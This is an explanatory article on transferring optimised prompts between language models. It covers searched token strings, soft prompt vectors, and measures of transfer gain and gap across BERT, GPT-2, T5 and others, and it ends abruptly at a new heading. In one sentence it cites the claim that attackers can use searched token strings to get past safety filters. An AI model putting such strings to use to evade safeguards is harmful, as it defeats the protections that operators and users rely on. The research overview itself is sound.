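# Moving learned prompts between language models, and why users of closed models steer them with text

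## Text prompts, vector prompts and what it means for a prompt to transfer

A prompt is the input a user or developer gives a language model to steer its output. It can be an instruction, a few worked examples, or sometimes a string of words that no person would write. People write most prompts by hand, but since about 2020 researchers have also used software to search for prompts that raise a model's score on a set of example tasks. This is usually called prompt optimisation, and it does not change the model. Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model to a task, changes the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and so requires access to them.

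Prompt transfer means taking a prompt learned on one model, the source, and using it on another, the target. This is useful for several practical reasons. Searching for a prompt takes less compute on a small model than on a large one. Providers also replace their models, and Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, argue that such an update should not break the software built on top. An organisation with private data may want to learn a prompt on its own machines and send only the finished text to a hosted model, as in *DP-OPT* (2023). Finally, many of the strongest models are closed, meaning that a company sells access but keeps the weights, so outsiders can experiment freely only on other models.

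Whether a learned prompt still works when moved to another language model depends a good deal on its form. Some learned prompts are text, while others are arrays of numbers that don't correspond to any text.

### From a sentence to a probability

LAMA tests how many facts a language model can complete, using unfinished sentences like "Dante was born in". A tokeniser, a small program that comes with the model, splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number that identifies its row in the model's embedding table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in everything the model computes afterwards.

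The length of the list is the embedding dimension, which is fixed for a given model. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described two sizes of a Google language model that researchers later often used to test prompt transfer. The embedding dimension is 768 in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large, and both have a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The embedding table of BERT-base therefore has 30,000 rows and 768 columns, or about 23 million numbers.

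If the tokeniser cuts the Dante sentence into five tokens, the lookup produces five rows of 768 numbers. BERT adds numbers to each row to mark the token's position. The 5 × 768 array then passes through 12 layers in BERT-base (BERT-large has 24), each of which recomputes every row using the other rows. From the last layer's output, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, ideally a high one for "Florence". A chat model follows the same steps to compute probabilities for the next token, then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. BERT instead fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it.

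Models have different vocabularies, so the same text can turn into a different number of tokens. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same chess puzzles and one-sentence instruction. The input averaged 426 tokens per call for GPT-5.6 Luna and 646 for Claude Haiku 4.5, though some of the difference may come from formatting that a provider's interface adds to the text.

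### Two places to put a prompt

After the embedding lookup, the model's layers operate only on the array of vectors, and they work the same way whether or not a row came from the embedding table. A prompt can therefore be supplied as text before the lookup or as vectors after it.

A hard prompt, also called a discrete prompt, is added before the lookup. It consists of ordinary tokens, so you can write it down and paste it into any text box. Putting "Name the city." in front of the Dante sentence adds a few rows to the array, each a copy of a row in the table.

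A soft prompt, or continuous prompt, is added after the lookup. It is an array S with L rows and d columns, where the designer chooses L and d is the model's embedding dimension. If the lookup has turned the input into an array X of n rows, the model processes the stacked array [S; X], which has L + n rows and d columns. The rows of S can hold any numbers, and after training they usually don't match any words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, described this method for T5, another Google model, and placed S before the input. Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, placed theirs after it. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which uses a model that takes both images and text, reports the best results with S between the image and the text.

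The numbers in S come from training on examples that pair an input x with a correct output y. Training looks for the array that makes the correct outputs most probable:

S* = arg max over S of Σ log P(y | [S; X]; θ)

The sum runs over all the training pairs, X is the embedded form of x, and θ is the model's weights. Training changes only S and leaves θ frozen, including the embedding table. A soft prompt has far fewer parameters than the model it steers. Lester and colleagues count 20,480 parameters (5 × 4,096) in a five-vector prompt for the largest T5, which has 11 billion. Qwen3-VL-8B, the open model used in *Your Model Already Knows*, also has an embedding dimension of 4,096, so a two-vector prompt has 8,192 parameters.

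Soft prompts tend to be more accurate than text prompts on the model they were trained on. Rakotonirina and colleagues compared prompting methods on LAMA across 15 language models, learning and testing each prompt on the same model. Hand-written prompts averaged 22.0% accuracy, token strings found by automatic search 32.6%, and soft prompts 43.4%. The advantage of soft prompts over searched strings was large on the GPT-2 models, but on BERT-base the searched strings were slightly more accurate (50.1% against 48.3%).

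### Why vectors can be trained and text has to be searched for

Training a soft prompt is ordinary gradient descent. For each of the L × d numbers in S, the training software computes how fast the log-probability of the right answer would rise if that number increased slightly. It then moves every number a little in the direction that raises the log-probability, and repeats; Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 such steps. Tokens are entries in a list, with nothing between entry 2,071 and entry 2,072, and those two entries may be unrelated words. The software can compute a gradient for a token's embedding, but a small step along it ends at a vector that belongs to no token. Finding a text prompt therefore means choosing among whole tokens, and the number of combinations is |V|^T, the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt's length (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *RLPrompt*). With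 BERT's 30,000 tokens and a prompt of five, that is about 2.4 × 10²² candidates.

Nobody tries them all. Methods for finding text prompts fall into three families:

- Gradient-guided token search: Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, use the gradient to shortlist token swaps, run the model on the shortlist and keep the best.
- Reinforcement learning: Deng and colleagues train a small network to generate the prompt, with the prompted model's score as the reward.
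- Rewriting by a language model: in the method of Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a language model receives a record of failures and produces a revised prompt, which survives if it scores better.

AutoPrompt builds prompts from real tokens and uses the gradient to shortlist candidates. It multiplies the embedding of every token in the vocabulary with the gradient at the position being revised to estimate how much swapping in that token would help. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing one word with another is a large change. The method therefore runs the model again on the top candidates (10 to 100 of them in the paper's sentiment experiments) and uses the measured results to choose among them. The resulting prompts look like "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which was the best prompt Shin and colleagues found for judging film reviews with RoBERTa,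 a relative of BERT.

Rewriting produces text closer to what a person would write, often a page of instructions with examples. According to *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026), most current methods of this kind repeat the same loop. They run a prompt on a small batch of examples, show the results to a language model, test its revision on other examples, and keep the revision if the score goes up. The families have begun to overlap. *RLPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, with a score as the training signal, to train an "advisor" model that reads a batch of another model's attempts and writes one fixed, readable prompt for that model.

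### Why the array does not fit

Suppose someone trains five soft-prompt vectors on BERT-base. The result is a 5 × 768 array, or 3,840 numbers. BERT-large cannot use this array because its layers only accept rows of 1,024 numbers, so the software stops with an error. For this reason, Wu and colleagues could test unchanged soft prompts only between models with matching dimensions. Padding each row with 256 zeros would remove the error but would not make the prompt portable, because the columns of two separately trained embedding tables have no shared meaning. For the same reason, a soft prompt is not portable just because two models have equal dimensions.

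The same request written in words avoids this difficulty. BERT-base and BERT-large can both tokenise "Name the city." A model with a different vocabulary may split the sentence into different tokens, but it then looks them up in its own embedding table, so the vectors have the right width.

Text prompts still vary in how much they depend on the model that produced them. *DP-OPT* requires a transferable prompt to be discrete and to have no ties to one model's embeddings or way of tokenising. Prompts found by automated search can fail the second requirement because the search can join word pieces into non-words. Rakotonirina and colleagues found AutoPrompt producing items such as "slalomgraphers". Another tokeniser may split that string in different places, so the target model receives different tokens from those selected in the search. The target model can still take the text as input, but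 how much of the prompt's effect transfers has to be measured, and there is more than one way to do so.

### Gain, gap and share

Write s(B, p) for the score of target model B with prompt p. Let p₀ be a baseline prompt, such as a plain one-line instruction, p_A the prompt learned on source model A, and p_B a prompt learned on B itself. Then:

- transfer gain = s(B, p_A) − s(B, p₀)
- transfer gap = s(B, p_B) − s(B, p_A)
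- share kept = transfer gain ÷ native gain, where native gain = s(B, p_B) − s(B, p₀)

The gain shows whether the borrowed prompt is better than the baseline, and the gap shows how much a user loses by not running the search again on their own model. The gain and the gap add up to the native gain.

In an invented example, model B answers 60% of a set of questions correctly with a plain instruction, 80% with a prompt optimised on B, and 66% with a prompt optimised on model A and used unchanged. A paper could fairly report that the prompt from A transfers, based on the transfer gain of 6 points, or that it does not, based on the transfer gap of 14 points. The share of the gain kept is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%.

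Published studies differ in which of these measures they report. Rakotonirina and colleagues report the gap, which is the target's accuracy with a borrowed prompt minus its accuracy with its own. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can stand in for closed ones, reports the gain over the target's baseline. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, report that gain too, along with the gains that models got from their own prompts on the same held-out examples. They tested four small open models with short pieces of advice that a larger model had distilled from each one's mistakes on programming tasks. The first two columns of figures in the table are from their paper, and the others are calculated from them. All figures are in percentage points except those in the last column.

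| Task | Native gain | Transfer gain | Transfer gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting exceptions | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 73% |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 75% |
| Predicting a program's input | 3.5 | −0.7 | 4.2 | −20% |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 | about −90% |

A borrowed prompt kept about three quarters of the benefit on exceptions and code generation, but slightly lowered the average target's score on the other two tasks. The share becomes unreliable when a model's own prompt helps little. In the last row that gain is only 0.8 points, so a rounding difference in either figure changes the percentage a lot, and with a gain of zero the share is undefined. On input prediction, 32 of the 60 individual transfers raised the target's score, even though the mean fell.

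The share can also exceed 100%. In the chess study, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 14.49% of the puzzles with the baseline instruction and 16.28% with the best method run on DeepSeek itself. With a prompt learned on Jev 1.13, a much weaker system, it solved 17.59%. The transfer gain was therefore 3.10 points against a native gain of 1.79, which makes the transfer gap negative and the share about 173%. The comparison somewhat favours the transferred prompt, because Lesort and colleagues picked it as the best single run on the same test puzzles, while the 16.28% averages three optimisation runs. Still, a share above 100% is possible because a "native" prompt is only the best one that a particular search found, which may not be the best for that model.

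Whether a prompt shows a gain, and how large a gain, also depends on the baseline. Lesort and colleagues deliberately used a minimal baseline, a single sentence asking for the best move, and say that they were not testing whether optimisation beats a carefully hand-written prompt. On LAMA, Wu and colleagues report that BERT-base scores 0% with random vectors, 30.6% with hand-written prompts and 50.6% with vectors trained on the model itself. A transferred prompt that scored 25% would be 25 points above the random vectors but 5.6 points below the hand-written prompts.

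### What a user can reach

Whether anyone can run these comparisons on a given model depends on how much of it they can get at. From most access to least:

- Weights: the user has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, train soft prompts and insert them.
- Vector input: someone else runs the model, but the user can send embeddings in place of tokens.
- Log-probabilities: the user sends text and gets back text, plus the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens.
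- Text only: the user sends text and gets back text.

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, offers the first level of access and all the others. API-only access means using a model through a provider's web interface, without its weights or internal values. It covers the remaining levels, though interfaces to closed chat models generally don't accept vectors from users. Rakotonirina and colleagues already cited GPT-3 as a powerful model that outsiders could reach only through text.

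The search methods need different levels of access to the model. Gradient-guided token search needs the weights of the model it searches on, but anyone can type the resulting string into a target model that accepts only text. Deng and colleagues need no gradients from the prompted model and describe it as a black box. However, their reward for classification tasks is the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of the most probable wrong one, which text output alone does not provide. *Surrogate Fidelity* also needs probabilities, because it uses log-odds to track how a borrowed prompt shifts a model's individual answers. Rewriting needs the least access, only the answers and a way to score them, so Lesort and colleagues could run it on both proprietary and open-weight models.

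Several providers sell an "embeddings" endpoint, which takes text and returns a vector for uses such as searching documents by meaning. The vector typically represents the whole passage and comes from a different model than the one that chats. Despite its name, the endpoint doesn't offer the vector input in the list above, because it gives users no way to feed a vector into a chat model. Pasting the numbers of a soft prompt into the chat box doesn't work either. The tokeniser would treat the numbers as text and split them into tokens, and the model would receive a long sequence of embeddings for those tokens instead of the five trained vectors.

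## Token strings searched on one model and tried on others

Rakotonirina and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of whether text prompts found by automatic search work on other language models. The 15 models they tested came out between 2018 and 2020, and the largest, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters. These models continue a text or fill in a blank, but don't follow instructions the way a chat model does. Their accuracy depends heavily on wording, and a string of odd tokens can beat a sentence written by a person. Newer models respond much better to ordinary requests, so Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) call the original purpose of such strings "somewhat obsolete" in *Evil twins are not that evil*, though they add that attackers can still use them to get past safety filters.

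### Fifteen models and 41 relations

The set covers the three main types of language model at the time. BERT, RoBERTa and their smaller distilled versions are masked models, which fill in blanks. The four sizes of GPT-2 are left-to-right models, which predict each token from the ones before it. BART and T5 are sequence-to-sequence models, in which one component processes the input and another generates the output.

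The task was LAMA, the fact-completion test. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. Each of the 41 relations gets its own prompt, so a good prompt has to carry some information about the relation. Because the models have different vocabularies, Rakotonirina and colleagues kept only facts whose answer appears in every vocabulary, which left 25,358 for testing. An answer counts as correct if it is the model's most probable token for the blank.

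For each relation and each source model, AutoPrompt chose five tokens to go between the subject and the blank. For place of death, the hand-written prompt is "X died in Y", and the one AutoPrompt found using BERT-base was "Xlland flees exilelessly downtown Y".

### How AutoPrompt chooses the tokens

Shin and colleagues' AutoPrompt starts from placeholder tokens and changes one position at a time. For each position, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model to choose among them.

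In the first phase, if the current token has embedding e_old and a candidate w has embedding e_w, swapping them changes the log-probability of the right answer by approximately

(e_w − e_old) · ∇ log p(correct answer)

The e_old term is the same for every candidate, so the software can rank the whole vocabulary by e_w · ∇ log p alone. This takes roughly one forward and one backward pass through the model.

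The second phase runs one more forward pass for each shortlisted candidate, using a different batch of facts. This helps to weed out tokens that suited only the first batch. Rakotonirina and colleagues ran 1,000 such rounds. AutoPrompt then returns the prompt that did best on held-out development data at any point in the search.

Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns, and any token that was an answer in the training data, so that the search couldn't put common answers in the prompt. Even so, they found that the prompts often just made the most common answer more likely. This could raise scores on LAMA, because always giving the most common object for each relation would be right 26.91% of the time.

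Both phases use only the source model. Nothing in the search favours tokens that would also work on another one.

### BERT-base as the source

AutoPrompt was most accurate on BERT-base. The table shows the accuracies (in percent) that Rakotonirina and colleagues reported for the BERT-base strings on other models. The last column is calculated from their figures, with the hand-written prompt as the baseline.

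| Target | Hand-written prompt | Prompt from BERT-base | Target's own prompt | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 35.81 | 47.01 | 49.52 | 82% |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.63 | 37.79 | 44.12 | 49% |
| DistilBERT | 6.75 | 15.75 | 29.79 | 39% |
| T5-large | 28.21 | 32.32 | 42.00 | 30% |
| T5-small | 14.94 | 15.78 | 31.44 | 5% |
| GPT-2 | 7.23 | 4.70 | 11.36 | −61% |
| GPT-2 XL | 16.98 | 18.34 | 15.42 | undefined |

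On BERT-large, the strings searched on BERT-base scored 47.01%, which is 11.20 points above the hand-written prompts' 35.81%. BERT-large's own strings gained 13.71 points, so the borrowed strings gave about 82% of that gain. On T5-large they gained 4.11 points out of 13.79, or about 30%, and on GPT-2 they did worse than the hand-written prompts. Across the 14 targets other than BERT-base, hand-written prompts averaged 21.1%, the BERT-base strings 25.2% and the targets' own strings about 31.6%, so the borrowed strings gave around 40% of the available gain on average. Twelve of the 14 did better with the borrowed strings than with the hand-written prompts, and 11 did better still with their own.

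The search on GPT-2 XL itself found prompts that did worse than the hand-written ones. The native gain is therefore negative and the share is meaningless, but the borrowed strings beat both the native and the hand-written prompts. The same happened on GPT-2 large. All the GPT-2 scores are below the 26.91% that comes from always giving the most common object, so they are weak evidence for or against transfer.

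In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) generated readable prompts by mining text and paraphrasing, then selected the best. These prompts were less optimised than AutoPrompt strings. When Rakotonirina and colleagues made that selection on BERT-large, the prompts averaged 23.96% across all 15 models, against 26.87% for the AutoPrompt strings from BERT-base. The mined and paraphrased prompts did better on four targets, including GPT-2 and BART-large. Rakotonirina and colleagues also copied soft prompts between models, but these mostly failed.

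Prompts generally transferred best between sizes of the same model and worst between model types. Prompts searched on larger models tended to lose more accuracy on other models, with a correlation of 0.6 between the source model's size and the average loss. Rakotonirina and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. Model type may be part of it, since the two largest models in the set are GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL, and the prompts AutoPrompt found on them worked poorly even on the model they were searched on.

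### Letting a second model judge

Rakotonirina and colleagues then changed the search to use two models. The generator supplies the gradients used to propose candidates, and the evaluator runs the candidates and determines which one to keep. A token that works only on the generator should then be less likely to be kept.

With BERT-base as generator and T5-large as evaluator, average accuracy over the 15 targets rose from 26.87% to 29.48%. Those averages include the two source models. On the other 13, which took no part in either search, the average rose from 24.7% to 27.4%, so the improvement wasn't limited to T5-large, which had helped to select the prompts. Eleven of the 13 improved, while BERT-large fell from 47.01% to 40.51% and DistilBERT fell slightly. GPT-2 rose from 4.70% to 10.19%, moving above its accuracy with the hand-written prompts. T5-large scored 44.51%, better than with the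 strings that AutoPrompt had found on T5-large alone.

Other pairs did less well:

| Generator | Evaluator | Average accuracy over 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 26.87% |
| BERT-base | T5-large | 29.48% |
| BERT-base | GPT-2 medium | 26.99% |
| T5-large | T5-large | 18.88% |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 medium | 18.94% |
| T5-large | GPT-2 medium | 15.98% |

T5-large with GPT-2 medium did worse than either model alone, so adding a second model does not by itself make prompts portable. To see what makes a good pair, Rakotonirina and colleagues combined BERT-base with each of the 15 models in both roles. BERT-base worked better on average as generator than as evaluator. They reason that the generator has more influence on the prompt, because the evaluator can only choose among the tokens it receives. When BERT-base was the generator, using a different model as evaluator transferred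 better in most cases than using BERT-base for both roles.

They also repeated the test on a harder subset of LAMA that leaves out facts a model can guess from a name alone, such as an Italian birthplace from an Italian-sounding name. The mixed BERT-base and T5-large prompts still averaged higher than the BERT-base ones, but by a smaller margin (21.72% against 19.90%).

### What the more portable strings look like

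The mixed search produced unnatural text, such as "X teaches modelling frescoes downtown in Y" for place of death and "X devised by billion fielding maker Y" for a product's manufacturer. Rakotonirina and colleagues compared these strings with those from BERT-base alone to test four guesses about portability.

The more portable mixed prompts were less similar in meaning to the hand-written prompts than the BERT-base prompts were, contrary to the initial guess that portable prompts would be more similar. Similarity in meaning did correlate with accuracy on the source model (above 0.9).

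They also expected portable prompts to contain more real words, since different tokenisers can split an invented word differently. Real words made up 81.7% of the BERT-base strings, 86.0% of the mixed ones and 99.4% of the hand-written prompts. But the prompts from BERT-base paired with GPT-2 medium had an even higher share than the mixed ones, 88.6%, and hardly transferred better than the BERT-base ones.

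After random shuffling, the BERT-base prompts kept 23.0% of their accuracy on the source model and the mixed prompts kept 27.9%. This fits the guess that portable prompts depend less on word order, although the difference is smaller than the variation between shufflings. Deleting the last token reduced accuracy sharply for the BERT-base prompts and less for the mixed prompts, which spread their information more evenly.

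These results don't show that real words or looser order cause better transfer. Prompts searched on T5-large alone are also unusually robust to shuffling and deletion, so the mixed prompts may have those traits only because T5-large was their evaluator. The effect of order also seems to depend on the model. In later work, *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) found that searched strings were less sensitive to shuffling than ordinary prompts on the Pythia models, somewhat more sensitive on Mistral, and about as sensitive on Vicuna.

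### Reinforcement learning and the effect of model size

RLPrompt, the reinforcement-learning method of Deng and colleagues, generates prompts using a frozen version of GPT-2 with a small trained layer of 3.1 million parameters. To test transfer, they took three sizes of RoBERTa and four of GPT-2, learned a set of two-token prompts for judging film reviews on each model, and tried each set on all seven.

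Many of the prompts worked well across model types. Those from GPT-2 medium scored 90.5% on RoBERTa-large, whose own prompts scored 90.7%. Those from RoBERTa-base scored 87.8% on GPT-2 large, whose own prompts scored 88.1%. Prompts from the distilled RoBERTa did badly on every GPT-2 model, scoring between 59.3% and 65.5%.

Deng and colleagues also report that prompts from small models do as well or better on large ones, while prompts from large models do much worse on small ones. RoBERTa-base prompts went from 88.2% on RoBERTa-base to 89.9% on RoBERTa-large, but GPT-2 large prompts fell from 88.1% on GPT-2 large to 69.6% on GPT-2 small. (These figures come from a heatmap whose caption and axis labels disagree about which models supplied the prompts. The reading here follows the labels, which match the paper's text.) Someone could therefore search on a small model, with less compute, and use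 the result on a large one.

Part of that asymmetry arises because the larger models in this test are mostly better classifiers, whichever prompts they use. The transfer gap corrects for this by comparing a transferred prompt with one searched on the target model itself. Calculated from the same heatmap, the gap averages 6.8 points when prompts move to a larger model in the same family and 4.6 when they move to a smaller one. The gap for moves to a larger model also varies widely, from 0.8 points between RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large to 12.7 between the smallest GPT-2 and GPT-2 large.

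Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of model size more cleanly by using the Pythia models, which were trained on the same data in the same order and differ only in their number of parameters. They searched for strings that make a model respond as it would to a given ordinary prompt, then measured how well the match held on models of other sizes. Strings transferred very well from larger models to smaller ones, and less well in the other direction. This is the reverse of what Deng and colleagues reported, and it fits poorly with the 0.6 correlation on LAMA. The three studies use different tasks and measures, and together they don't support a general rule about whether to search on a small model or a large one.

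### PEZ: searching with vectors and testing with tokens

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, describe a method called PEZ that borrows the convenience of soft prompts but ends with text. It keeps two versions of the prompt, a continuous array P, which can hold any numbers, and a projected array P′, which holds only embeddings of real tokens. The search starts by filling P with the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens. Each step then goes as follows:

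1. Replace every vector in P by the nearest embedding in the model's vocabulary, which gives P′.
2. Run the model with P′ on a batch of examples and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient g of the loss at P′.
4. Update the continuous array: P ← P − γg, where γ is the step size.

After the last step, the software projects P once more and outputs the tokens.

PEZ's separate continuous copy of the prompt lets small steps add up. Suppose embeddings had one dimension, with one token at 0 and another at 1, and the gradient at 0 moved the prompt up by 0.2 per step. A method that projects after every update and discards the unprojected value would move from 0 to 0.2, return to 0, and repeat this forever. PEZ also computes the gradient at 0, but its continuous copy moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is the one at 1. PEZ computes every gradient at real tokens, whereas training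 a soft prompt freely and rounding it to tokens at the end usually ruins the prompt.

Wen and colleagues searched for prompts on GPT-2 Large, then tried the five best from each method on four larger models. The task was again judging film reviews. The first row of the table uses only the template "It was" followed by a blank. The AutoPrompt row uses a variant that needs less compute because it takes a gradient step and projects, without testing a list of candidates. FluentPrompt is a related method that adds random noise to each step.

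| Method | GPT-2 Large (source) | GPT-2 XL | T5 (3B) | OPT (2.7B) | OPT (6.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 80.84% | 73.85% | 52.75% | 72.48% | 58.72% |
| AutoPrompt variant | 87.56% | 78.19% | 56.01% | 73.69% | 65.28% |
| FluentPrompt | 88.33% | 78.53% | 55.64% | 70.39% | 61.74% |
| PEZ without fluency term | 88.12% | 77.80% | 61.12% | 76.93% | 71.72% |
| PEZ with fluency term | 88.05% | 79.72% | 63.30% | 77.18% | 72.39% |

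The methods perform almost equally on the source model and differ only after transfer. On the larger models, PEZ with the fluency term gained between 4.7 and 13.7 points over the template, but none of those models reached the accuracy that GPT-2 Large had with the same prompts. The table has no prompts searched on the target models themselves, so it shows the transfer gain but not the transfer gap.

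The fluency term is a penalty for token sequences that the language model finds improbable. The search minimises

(1 − λ) × task loss + λ × fluency loss

with λ set to 0.003. Wen and colleagues credit this term with better transfer. On film reviews the evidence for that is thin, since it added between 0.3 and 2.2 points and the standard errors are larger than the differences. The two rival methods in the table also used a fluency term, and PEZ without one still beat them on three of the four larger models.

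News classification gives stronger support. PEZ without the fluency term scored 77.06% on GPT-2 Large, the source model, but only 59.45% on GPT-2 XL, with large variation between prompts. Adding the term raised the GPT-2 XL score to 67.59% and left the GPT-2 Large score almost unchanged at 76.94%, so testing only on the source model would have missed the improvement.

Even with the term, the prompts are far from fluent. One for film reviews contains "immatureollywood MandarinollywoodThis energetic screenplay".

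### Does readable wording help?

Two other studies found that favoring fluent prompts made results worse, but they tested the prompts on the same model used for the search, so their results need not contradict those of Wen and colleagues. Deng and colleagues restricted their search to tokens that GPT-2 considered likely continuations, on a task where GPT-2 XL rewrites restaurant reviews to reverse their sentiment. Fluent prompts such as "I love my life (" scored about 47 on their combined measure of content, style and fluency, while unrestricted ones, including "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", averaged 61.4. Melamed and colleagues found that a fluency penalty made their strings worse substitutes for the original prompts. A constraint on wording can lower the score on the search model, because it rules out some of the best strings for that model, and still improve the score on other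 models.

*DP-OPT* also suggests that readable prompts transfer better. Prompts made by projection to nearby tokens lost 6.9% accuracy when moved to another model, which the paper attributes to their incoherence. Fluent prompts written by Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, gained 4.9% accuracy when moved to Llama-2-70B and 8% on OpenAI's DaVinci-003. However, both targets are stronger than Vicuna-7B, so part of the gain probably comes from the target model and would have appeared with other prompts too.

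Even readable prompts may not work well on another model. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) tested optimised plain-English instructions for school mathematics problems on four models that had not been used to optimise them. On OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning beat every optimised one. Lesort and colleagues found a similar dependence on the target model among models from 2026.

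### Shared language or one model's quirks

The usual explanation for transfer is that language models learn from similar text. If "absolutely" often comes before a strong opinion in English, then any model with enough English in its training data can pick up the connection. Deng and colleagues noticed that searches for prompts to judge reviews kept finding such words, including "Absolutely", "Totally" and "downright". "Absolutely" alone gave 91.7% accuracy on RoBERTa-large and 87.8% on GPT-2 large.

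In the same experiment, combining several of these words into "Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute" raised accuracy slightly on RoBERTa-large, to 92.7%, but lowered it to 73.8% on GPT-2 large. The combination helped only RoBERTa-large, even though the words are ordinary English and "Absolutely" alone works well on both models.

Strings that look like nonsense can also contain words that different models understand. Melamed and colleagues searched on Vicuna-7B for strings to replace 100 ordinary requests, then sent the strings to other models and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Of the 100 strings, 71 got the top grade on Vicuna-7B itself, 75 on Google's Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and only 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. The replacement for "Name two ways to aerate soil" was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", and a capable chat model could guess the request from the words that remain. The search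 also started from a readable prompt suggested by GPT-4, which made keywords more likely to survive.

*Evil twins are not that evil* analysed the individual tokens in such strings, mainly on Pythia-6.9B. Each string had ten tokens and made the model produce one particular continuation. In 73% of the strings, at least one token could be removed without changing the output. Other tokens were fillers, which worked just as well when replaced with many unrelated tokens, and some were keywords, which could be replaced only with related ones, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token was almost impossible to replace, and it usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the output. Ordinary sentences behaved in much the same way, and on average 61% of their tokens were removable. This suggests that searched strings exploit patterns in how the model also responds to normal text. But the study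 tested each string only on its own source model, and those patterns may differ in other models even if they apply to normal text.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) cites work on two OPT models in which searched prompts tended to activate different internal pathways than natural language did. It also cites a finding that small changes to individual tokens can spoil such prompts.

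The LAMA results allow a rough check on the role of training text. BERT-large was trained on the same text as BERT-base and kept 82% of the gain, which fits the explanation, but DistilBERT was also trained on that text and kept only 39%. DistilRoBERTa was trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, yet it kept about 46% of the gain while GPT-2 lost accuracy. Similar data is clearly not sufficient. Unlike GPT-2, DistilRoBERTa is a masked model like BERT, so a shared way of handling blanks may matter as much as shared text.

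Longer or harder optimisation can also push a prompt towards the source model's quirks. Wen and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to search for prompts that describe an image, then gave the prompts to the image generator Stable Diffusion. Longer prompts kept improving the match according to that CLIP model, but prompts of about 16 tokens produced the best images. Cutting a prompt down too far can have the same effect. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened worked examples for as long as they still worked on the source model. The shortened example from Gemma-2-9B scored 96.7% on average on five other models, while the one from Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of them, because the cutting had removed content that the other models needed but Qwen did not.

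## Soft prompts copied between models of the same embedding dimension

BERT-base and RoBERTa-base both use embeddings of 768 numbers, so a soft prompt trained on one can be copied into the other. But for most pairs of models with the same embedding dimension, the copied prompt doesn't work.

Wu and colleagues trained five vectors for each of the 41 LAMA relations on one model, then tested them unchanged on another model with the same embedding dimension.

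| Source | Target | Copied soft prompt | Target's own soft prompt | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | 0.11% | 46.24% | 20.48% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 0.12% | 50.56% | 30.64% |
| BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | 6.27% | 41.06% | 23.59% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-large | 0.49% | 51.97% | 32.22% |

Three of the four copied prompts scored below 0.5%, barely better than random vectors, which score 0.00% on all four targets. The BERT-large prompts scored 6.27% on RoBERTa-large, still 17 points below the hand-written prompts. Wu and colleagues don't explain why these prompts transferred better. With hand-written prompts as the baseline, the transfer gain is negative in every row.

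Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the same kind of test among seven models with 768-dimensional embeddings. They had also searched for token strings on BERT-base, so text and vectors from the same source can be compared on the same facts. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Target | Hand-written prompt | Token strings from BERT-base | Soft prompts from BERT-base | Target's own soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
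| BERT-base | 34.82 | 50.09 | 48.25 | 48.25 |
| DistilBERT | 6.75 | 15.75 | 11.89 | 46.41 |
| RoBERTa-base | 26.36 | 32.31 | 2.27 | 46.17 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 23.80 | 31.71 | 2.12 | 45.26 |
| BART-base | 22.95 | 28.98 | 1.20 | 44.30 |
| T5-base | 24.35 | 29.26 | 4.17 | 42.08 |
| GPT-2 | 7.23 | 4.70 | 0.01 | 40.57 |

(The figures for copied vectors treat the columns of the original table as the source models, which is the convention in the paper's other tables.)

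The strings and the soft prompts score about the same on BERT-base, but on the last five models in the table the strings average 25.4% and the soft prompts 2.0%. The strings beat the hand-written prompts on four of those five models, and the soft prompts do so on none.

The little accuracy that remains depends more on the target model than on the source. T5-base scored between 2.9% and 4.9% with soft prompts from each of the other six models, while GPT-2 never scored above 0.15%. Perhaps some targets produce a few common answers whichever model the soft prompt comes from, but Rakotonirina and colleagues did not test this. The two studies share one pair of models, BERT-base to RoBERTa-base, but their accuracies for it differ (0.11% and 2.27%). Part of the difference may come from the vocabulary filter that Rakotonirina and colleagues applied to the facts.

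### Distilled models and their teachers

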